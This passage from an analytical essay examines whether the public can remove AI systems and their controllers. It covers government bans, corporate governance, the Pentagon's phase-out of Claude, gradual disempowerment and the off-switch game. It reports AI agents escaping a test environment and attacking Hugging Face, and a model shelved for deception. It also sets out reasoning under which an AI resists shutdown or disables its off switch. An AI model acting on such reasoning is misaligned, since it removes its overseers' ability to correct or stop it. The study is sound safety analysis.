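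Italy's order was about as fast as the American one, and users went without the service for about as long. But only people in Italy lost access, and the regulator published its reasons and then a list of changes OpenAI had to make. So the company knew how to return to the country, and outsiders could judge whether it had done enough.

The European public doesn't hold any of these powers directly. Anyone who believes a system breaks the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but they can't make it order a withdrawal. Voters can't dismiss the AI Office either. The European Parliament, which they elect, can force the whole Commission to resign, but only by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and it would be very unlikely to do so over one model. In Wilmington, by contrast, 1,122 signatures were enough to let voters decide by referendum.

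### Which public holds the veto?

The removal view assumes that it is clear who belongs to "the public". The law defines who can vote in a city council election, but when an AI model has users in most of the world's countries, the people who can block it are often different from the people who would feel the effects.

Even the local votes excluded some of the people affected. Only residents of one district could vote on Perkins, though the whole city had granted the tax breaks. A data centre's demand for electricity can raise bills across a region, and the centre may draw on water that several towns share. But neighbours outside the town that approves it have no vote, and neither do the customers who would have used its computers.

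The June order left far more people without a say. A hospital in Spain or a software company in Kenya that had started using Fable 5 on Wednesday could find it gone by the weekend. Its staff couldn't vote for the American government or punish it afterwards. The order didn't mention Americans, who lost access too but could at least write to their representatives in Congress.

This matters because of the deterrence condition. If all the voters who can remove an official live in one country, harm to people elsewhere doesn't threaten the official's job unless those voters care about it. An American president could be perfectly responsive to Americans and still have no reason to think about users in Kenya. Likewise, if the European Commission forced a model to change, the company might change it everywhere to avoid running two versions, and people outside Europe would have had no part in the decision.

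Some political philosophers hold the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle seems to favour the Spanish hospital, but it is hard to apply. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. A world referendum on each new model isn't practical, and it would bring back the problem of majority cycles if voters had three or more versions to choose from.

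A narrower alternative is to give a say in a decision to the people it binds. On that view, Wilmington's residents have a good claim to decide its zoning, and foreign nationals have a good claim against a directive that names them, though not necessarily a right to vote on it. Giving them reasons and a chance to object, which contestation requires anyway, would have provided some protection without a global electorate.

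People abroad have some power through their own governments. The Italian and European examples show that a state can keep a foreign company's model off its market, and access to a large market is valuable to the company. Since August, the Commission has been able to ask a company to withdraw a model from Europe and fine it for refusing, but it can't make a company keep a model running there against an American directive. Users can therefore keep a model only as long as no government with the power to block it does so.

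The veto also applies only within a country's borders, so it may not protect people there from a model used elsewhere. Suppose a model hosted in the United States helps criminals break into hospital computers in Brazil. Brazil can block the service on its own territory, but the criminals may be in another country, using a version that remains legal there. Only the US government could then withdraw the model within hours, and Brazilian voters can't remove that government.

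## Can the public remove the people who control AI companies?

Blocking an AI model does not remove the people who control it. When Claude Fable 5 came back after eighteen days, the same people were running Anthropic. The public does not vote on who leads an AI company. Normally, shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The leading AI companies have altered that arrangement, so it takes some research to find out who chooses the directors and how those people are themselves chosen.

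### Who appoints the directors

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to serve a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose this structure. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the foundation would therefore keep control of the board even if it sold its 26% stake.

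The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most of them also sit on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general required at least two directors who don't, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, counts two out of 11. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. If the company's board failed to dismiss a bad chief executive, the foundation could not step in unless some of the same people changed their minds.

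Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. But according to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Any four of them can decide how to cast that vote, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. People who bought ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock but have no general vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

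The share sale therefore strengthened the founders. Before the sale, outside investors elected one director, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders' share now decides that seat too. That share will lapse only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

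The founders still can't choose most of the board, so the trust's four directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The trustees, like OpenAI's foundation directors, choose their own successors. Anthropic had four trustees when it filed its prospectus, so three could carry a vote. But Zinner notes that one of the trust's four appointments needs additional approval, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has also been slow to use its power. In early October, one of its four board seats had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the deciding vote in most ties.

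Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, owns well under a fifth of the company's stock but controls around 60% of the votes, because he holds shares with ten votes each. Meta's board could dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. Most of the votes he doesn't control have supported proposals to give every share one vote, but he has defeated those proposals every time.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who elects those directors | Who chooses the electors |
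|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The foundation's board | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The trust (four seats) and a shareholder vote that the founders control (three seats) | Existing trustees choose new ones; the founders hold their share by right |
| Meta | The company's board | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Nobody |

### How OpenAI's board lost to Sam Altman

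Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. However, the non-profit did once try to dismiss the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to do this. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned that day.

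Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before everyone else. Over the weekend, investors pressed for his return. Many employees had money at stake too, because they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt.

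The directors held out at first. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

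Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The directors had the same legal power on Tuesday as on Friday, but different options. On Friday they could choose between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday, if they didn't take him back, he and most of the staff would probably go to Microsoft, leaving OpenAI almost empty and the non-profit with no power over him. The city's voters faced a similar problem when the case for removing their housing system depended on what would replace it. In OpenAI's case, the person the board was trying to remove helped determine the alternative.

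The board might have won if it had given employees more reason to take its side and had a permanent successor ready. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. Boards may still be able to dismiss a popular chief executive, but the episode suggests that the threat of removal will do little to deter misconduct that employees and investors don't mind.

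The letter was democratic only among OpenAI's employees, more than nine in ten of whom signed it. The non-profit's stated mission was to benefit humanity, and the employees were a tiny part of humanity with an unusual financial interest in the outcome. They could make their threat only because OpenAI couldn't operate without them, which may change as AI takes over more of their work.

Anthropic has since given its employees a separate class of share, which votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right about the power to overrule the trust, Anthropic's founders and staff could do by vote what their counterparts at OpenAI did by threatening to leave. Anthropic's big suppliers also resemble Microsoft in 2023. Their shares carry no general vote, but Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence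 that a supplier has used those contracts to pressure the company.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

A veto inside OpenAI was more successful in 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

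Shelving a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive. Nobody had to leave OpenAI, and it had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. Still, OpenAI accepted the financial cost of a delay while competitors were releasing models every few weeks.

The foundation's board had ultimate authority over the decision. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These are unusually strong rules for a private company. But the people who apply them choose their own successors, and they could have accepted the model's test results without asking anyone outside. Americans who thought the model unsafe could not have stopped its release without a lawsuit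 or a government order like the one against Fable 5, and they might never have learned about the tests.

### Attorneys general and the courts

Voters in California and Delaware have an indirect influence over OpenAI that other people lack, because they elect the attorneys general who supervise charities there. OpenAI needed both officials not to object to its restructuring. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. It judges the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

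The agreement with California gives the attorney general information more than control. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the plan, but would have to go to court to stop it. The agreement doesn't let the attorney general appoint or dismiss anyone.

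The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it or the company moves its headquarters out of California, which matters more to Californians than to OpenAI's users elsewhere.

California has since taken OpenAI to court. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general had opened an investigation by August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, the state sued both the foundation and the company (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

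The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. If California wins, a judge could fine OpenAI and order it to test its models more safely. This would override the company's decisions, but its managers would probably keep their jobs.

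Anthropic has never been a charity, so the attorneys general have no comparable role there. Delaware law does let some shareholders sue a public benefit corporation whose directors neglect its public purpose. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, a group of shareholders needs at most $2 million worth of stock to sue. People who own no shares can't sue this way, even if the company's models harm them.

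Public authorities have occasionally forced an executive out of a post. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, sued Elon Musk over tweets about taking the carmaker Tesla private. In a settlement, Musk gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remained its chief executive. Voters influence such cases only indirectly, by electing the president who nominates the commissioners.

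Competition law can shrink the company a person controls. The US Federal Trade Commission spent five years trying to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp, but a judge ruled against it in November 2025. Even if the agency had won, Zuckerberg would still have run the rest of Meta.

### Should the public be able to dismiss them?

Investors could object that they bought shares on published terms, including who would run the company, and that a public power of dismissal would change those terms after they had paid. This argument is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies, because Anthropic told buyers of ordinary shares in its prospectus that they generally couldn't affect an election of directors "regardless of how they vote". Dismissing a founder would take power from the other founders and the trust, but not from those buyers. In any case, American law already limits who may run some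 private businesses. Bank regulators can remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct and ban them from the industry, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

Voters' lack of expertise is a better reason for caution. A director can read a model's test results and question the people who ran the tests, while most voters would have to judge a chief executive from the news. They might dismiss a careful executive after an unavoidable accident, or keep a reckless one who had been lucky. Recall votes on council members have the same weakness, but a council member's decisions are usually easier to follow.

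The danger of political abuse seems to me the most serious objection.

 

A government with the power to dismiss AI executives could use it against one who refused to lift safety limits on the company's models. In 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on military use and designated it a supply-chain risk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation. If officials could have dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could have tried to replace him with someone more willing to lift the limits.

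In Riker's account, voters can dismiss an official without a reason, which protects them from the government. A government that could remove company executives just as freely would threaten anyone who stood up to it. A removal power like the one bank regulators have, with defined grounds and a right to go to court, would be much safer. It would also be much narrower, covering executives who broke the law or concealed a dangerous test result, but not those who were lawfully building AI that most people didn't want.

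The public may not need to dismiss executives if it can take their products out of use. Few people want to elect the head of a car company, partly because regulators can order a recall of dangerous cars. This argument applies to AI only if someone can still take a system out of use once hospitals, employers and governments rely on it.

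## What makes an AI system hard to remove once it is in use?

The city in the housing example can replace its AI system with the rival company's, which removes one supplier, or give the work back to staff, which ends one use of AI. A city might also want to stop using AI altogether, in its clinics, schools and tax office as well as its housing department. Any of these can be difficult even when nobody is trying to prevent it.

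### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days from 6 March 2026 to remove the company's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that contractors also had to stop using the products for defence work. Courts disagreed about whether the blacklisting was lawful, but Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

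By then the military relied on Claude, the first AI model approved for its classified networks. It used Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and automated tasks that people had built with Claude.

Removing an AI system can take more work than swapping its model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said the swap is simple. But engineers then had to rebuild the software around the model, and each replacement needed security approval. Staff also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

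Some contractors may not have known they were using Claude, because software companies often build on one another's products. The deadline also slipped. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first announcement implied 27 August, Davies's March memo implied 2 September, and a nearly identical April memo moved the date to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that the Air Force didn't issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May.

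Nobody seems to have published the total cost of replacing Claude at the Pentagon, but Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes some of the burden. Staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers faced losing AI agents they had built. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed on purpose because they were still using Claude. Others prepared for its return in case the dispute ended, and a removal order is harder to enforce when people expect it to be reversed.

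Most of the work moved faster than Saunders feared. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of it had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to the BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But several people told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Michael's account and theirs could both be true if the last 10% included intelligence work outside Maven.

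Davies had reserved for herself the power to grant exemptions. They were limited to mission-critical activities with no viable alternative, and applicants needed a plan for managing the risk. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how many she granted. The best-known exception is the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. In April, two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, despite the ban.

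The reason was partly a shortage of chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that the intelligence agencies did not have enough new chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies, but Mythos could run on older chips. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement. Even so, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

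The Pentagon removed a supplier from nearly all its work in about seven months, during a war. It made an exception where it had no good substitute. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to praise the replacements.

But the military did not give up AI. To return Maven's work to human analysts, it would have had to hire and train many more of them or examine far fewer targets. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take people days.

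### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June because it was a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the original files and stop offering downloads, but it can't delete other people's copies, which keep working without any contact with the developer.

Withdrawing an AI model can achieve little once other people have copies, as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which the model's training data came, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless the models had added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users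 of the site soon offered the same files.

A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone posted the files online.

Regulators can still make an open-weight model harder to get and use. They can order websites to take it down, stop companies from selling products built on it and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes. They can also pressure the companies that rent out computers, at least in countries that cooperate. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. These take up roughly 700 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer, so most people who want the full model have to use somebody else's machines.

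The same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the order applied to DeepSeek's own service, and anyone with suitable computers could still run R1.

Open weights make it easier to remove the company that maintains a system. A city that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can hire another company without changing the model. But if the model itself turns out to be dangerous, the public has no complete remedy once the weights are published, so a veto before release is worth much more than a power to remove the model afterwards.

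### Users who want the old model back

Users may be unhappy to lose a system even when its substitute does the same work. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Sam Altman promised the next day to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

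Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 social media posts about #Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, and others had formed an emotional bond with it. Lai also found that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about their rights.

These posts don't show how many people felt this way, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it, because only paying users could choose it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. In October 2025, OpenAI had separately estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed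 signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Attachment is a problem for relying on removal because people may love the trait that makes a system harmful. Some of the people most at risk may fight hardest to keep it. GPT-4o's warmth was close to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw one version of the model in April 2025. Families also sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, which OpenAI disputed.

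A group this small would have little influence in a referendum, but it can have a lot over a company or a council, which mostly hears from people who feel strongly. OpenAI gave in to protests within days the first time it withdrew GPT-4o, but the second withdrawal succeeded after most users had moved on. Attachment may therefore delay a removal more often than it prevents one, although GPT-4o's users had newer models to turn to. People might resist longer if the city wanted to remove AI companions altogether.

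### Rivals who keep theirs

A country that removes an AI system also has to consider what other countries will do. Italy was without ChatGPT for part of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects by comparing the work of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found that Italians made much more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

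The fall was brief, and in 2023 programmers relied on AI much less than they do now. The recovery also isn't good evidence that Italians could easily manage without ChatGPT, since many seem to have found a way to keep using it.

A simple game shows why two countries might both keep a technology that they would both prefer to remove. The numbers are invented, and each shows how well the first country does:

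| | The rival keeps AI | The rival removes AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first country keeps AI | 2 | 4 |
| The first country removes AI | 0 | 3 |

If the rival keeps AI, the first country gets 2 by keeping it and 0 by removing it. If the rival removes AI, the first country gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by removing it. The first country does better by keeping AI in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore keep AI and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both removed it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the countries could escape it with an agreement if each could check that the other was complying.

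The same reasoning applies to firms. An insurer that stops using AI to process claims may have to charge more than its competitors and lose customers, whatever its managers think of the technology. The reasoning fails when a system harms whoever uses it. Robodebt cost the Australian government a large settlement, and ending it sooner would not have put Australia at a disadvantage.

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because OpenAI, xAI and Google were all competing for military work. But competition with China gives the Pentagon a strong reason not to remove AI as a whole. Analysts cited by 吳 thought that even replacing one supplier might make the military less flexible in that rivalry, because it would mean removing an established tool and starting again.

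### When the threat stops being credible

All these costs weaken the threat of removal, because controllers have less to fear if they expect people to back down. Suppose the company behind K plans to sell applicants' files, which would do residents $40 million of harm over the next few years. Replacing K would cost residents $50 million in new software, retraining and delayed applications. Voters who compare the two will keep K, so the company can get away with any harm that costs residents less than $50 million.

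The deterrence condition requires the chance of removal after bad conduct (p_bad) to exceed the chance after good conduct (p_good) by a large enough margin. As removal becomes harder, voters become less likely to remove a company, whether it behaves well or badly. The fall in p_good does not itself weaken deterrence, but p_bad falls too, and as both approach zero, so does the gap between them.

If p_good falls to 0.01 and p_bad to 0.04, the contract becomes safer and therefore worth more to the company, which helps deterrence a little. But if the company looks ahead no further than ten contract terms, each worth 4, the contract is worth at most 40 to it. The expected loss from misconduct is then at most 40 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 1.2, which is too small to deter even misconduct worth 2.

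People don't always make this calculation. They sometimes punish a company out of anger, even at a loss to themselves. A large customer may also gain from making an example of one supplier, because the others will be more careful afterwards. The Pentagon's other suppliers now know that it will put up with months of disruption to get rid of a company. But they have learned to avoid disagreeing with the Pentagon, which isn't necessarily misconduct.

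The threat remains much stronger against a single supplier than against AI in general:

| What people would remove | Example | Main obstacles | How credible the threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | The Pentagon replaces Claude | Rebuilding software, retraining staff | Fairly credible if there are good substitutes |
| One use | The city gives housing applications back to staff | Experienced staff have left, some residents prefer the AI | Less credible the longer the AI has done the work |
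| AI as a whole | A country stops using AI in every office and firm | Rivals keep theirs, copies remain | Hardly credible in 2026 |

It may not matter much that a threat to give up AI altogether is weak. No country could credibly threaten to give up electricity, but a city can still replace an electricity company that cheats its customers. Similarly, the threat of losing its contract can stop an AI company from selling people's files, even if everyone knows the city will keep using AI.

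This comparison works for harms that some suppliers cause and others avoid. It doesn't help when the harm comes from using AI at all, as the city's S-first voters believe. They need a credible threat to end the use, and that threat becomes less credible every year. When the city first installed K, it could have sent the applications back to the people who had been handling them a month earlier. Ten years later, many of those people will have retired, and nobody will have trained replacements because the job no longer exists.

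### Gradual disempowerment

People still have the power to remove AI, though they may find removal too expensive. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose much of the influence that this power depends on, even if no AI system tries to seize control.

Institutions serve people partly because people make explicit choices, for example as voters and customers, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If a government treats its people very badly, they may strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out orders, so it has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content even between elections.

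AI could remove this second reason. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use them, even those whose leaders have doubts. Governments might then get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of from people's wages, and run their offices and armies with far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that profit from AI could use some of the money to lobby for rules that speed up the change, while AI-made media could make it seem normal. Elections might continue, but officials would have less and less reason to care about voters. The researchers think people's loss of influence could eventually become irreversible.

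The 1986 Philippine election is an example of a vote that needed other kinds of power to enforce it. President Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won that February, but many Filipinos believed he had stolen the election. Huge crowds gathered in Manila, large parts of the army abandoned him, and he fled the country. The voters had chosen to remove Marcos, but he lost power because he couldn't govern without the soldiers who had deserted him.

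One objection is that democracies already look after people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on wages and can't usefully go on strike, yet governments spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. This suggests that votes give people power even when their labour isn't needed. But pensioners live among workers whose labour is still needed and who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether governments would treat voters as well if almost nobody's labour were needed.

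Oil provides a closer comparison, since a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. The evidence therefore doesn't show that governments inevitably stop serving people whose taxes they don't need, and it gives some hope that strong institutions can survive the change. But even Norway needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and courts, so oil tests only part of the argument.

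Critics can also reply that AI might make people more powerful. With a faithful AI adviser, people could follow politics more closely, notice when officials were neglecting them and organise in response. That would be a real advantage, but companies and governments would have advisers too, probably better ones, and an adviser can't restore the bargaining power people lose when nobody needs their work.

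People may see these changes coming and still fail to stop them, because it is hard to decide when to act. Voters do have time, since most adults still earn wages and pay taxes, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is a qualitative argument that doesn't estimate how fast the change would happen. But each replacement may look sensible by itself, like the city's decision to automate housing applications, and voters are seldom asked about the combined effect. By the time it worries them, they may have to reverse hundreds of such decisions at once while competing with countries that have reversed none.

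## What if the AI or its controllers work against removal?

High costs can keep an AI system in use even when nobody defends it. Removal is even harder if the system or its controllers try to prevent it. The system might disable its off switch or hide evidence that would lead people to shut it down. Its controllers might use it to stay in power after the public has dismissed them.

### Why an AI might resist shutdown

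In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep running. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, illustrated the point with a robot told to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because it could work out that being switched off would stop it from delivering the coffee.

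Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds gaps in this argument. An AI may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Thorstad's dog, for example, drops something it has found and wants to eat when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request. Thorstad focuses mainly on catastrophes. In those cases, a request to stop is strong evidence that something terrible is about to happen, which would set back most goals.

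The removal view requires more than this. Riker's voters can dismiss an official who has done nothing wrong, and the city's S-first voters want to switch off its housing system, K, even if K is lawful and accurate. K would then have to accept a request that doesn't warn of any problem.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have its own reasons to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, an AI tries to do what is best for one human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

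Suppose the AI estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a human who never errs will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI does best to wait and leave its off switch working, because the human's decision reflects information that the AI lacks.

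Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1.

The limit of 0.4 is the same as the AI's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI leans towards acting, it defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. The limit therefore falls as the AI grows more confident:

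| AI's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The AI waits only if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

Sometimes an AI would be right to act without giving people the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that is confident and mistaken would use the same reasoning to withhold the switch when people need it most.

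A designer can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything. If K were never sure of anything and asked a housing officer to confirm every application, the city would have gained little by replacing its staff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

They also assumed that the AI can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the human errs with probability 0.2, which makes waiting worth 4. If the AI could instead disable the switch, investigate for itself and decide with an error rate of 0.05, doing so would be worth 5.5. Later work extended the game to cases where the AI knows things the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that this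 work found even an AI with the right goals may resist shutdown in such cases. An AI that had read every housing file in the city would often know things the human doesn't.

More fundamentally, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to an AI already trying to serve the human's interests, and nobody has a reliable way to build one.

### When the human is a public

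The human in the off-switch game has a utility function, a consistent scale of how good each outcome would be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error, but an error is still a departure from what the human really wants. A public in a majority cycle has no utility function. If K tried to work out whether the city as a whole wanted it to continue, it would find that a majority preferred S to K but preferred K to R.

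A vote may also be weak evidence of how well K has done its job. In the city, a rumour about the replacement could decide whether K stayed. K could then disregard the result and carry on, much as the AI in the model disregards a coin toss. Besides giving officials no reason to behave well, as Mackie complained, random removal gives an AI of this kind no reason to accept being removed.

An AI that defers only to people whose judgment it trusts would respect voters' sensible decisions but might ignore the rest. So the off-switch game offers the least protection when voters use their power badly, which is when Riker's theory most needs it.

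### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described a different aim, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction whatever it believes about the correction's merits. Thorstad lists their four conditions:

- It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
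- It tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, when they break.
- It keeps itself correctable as it develops.

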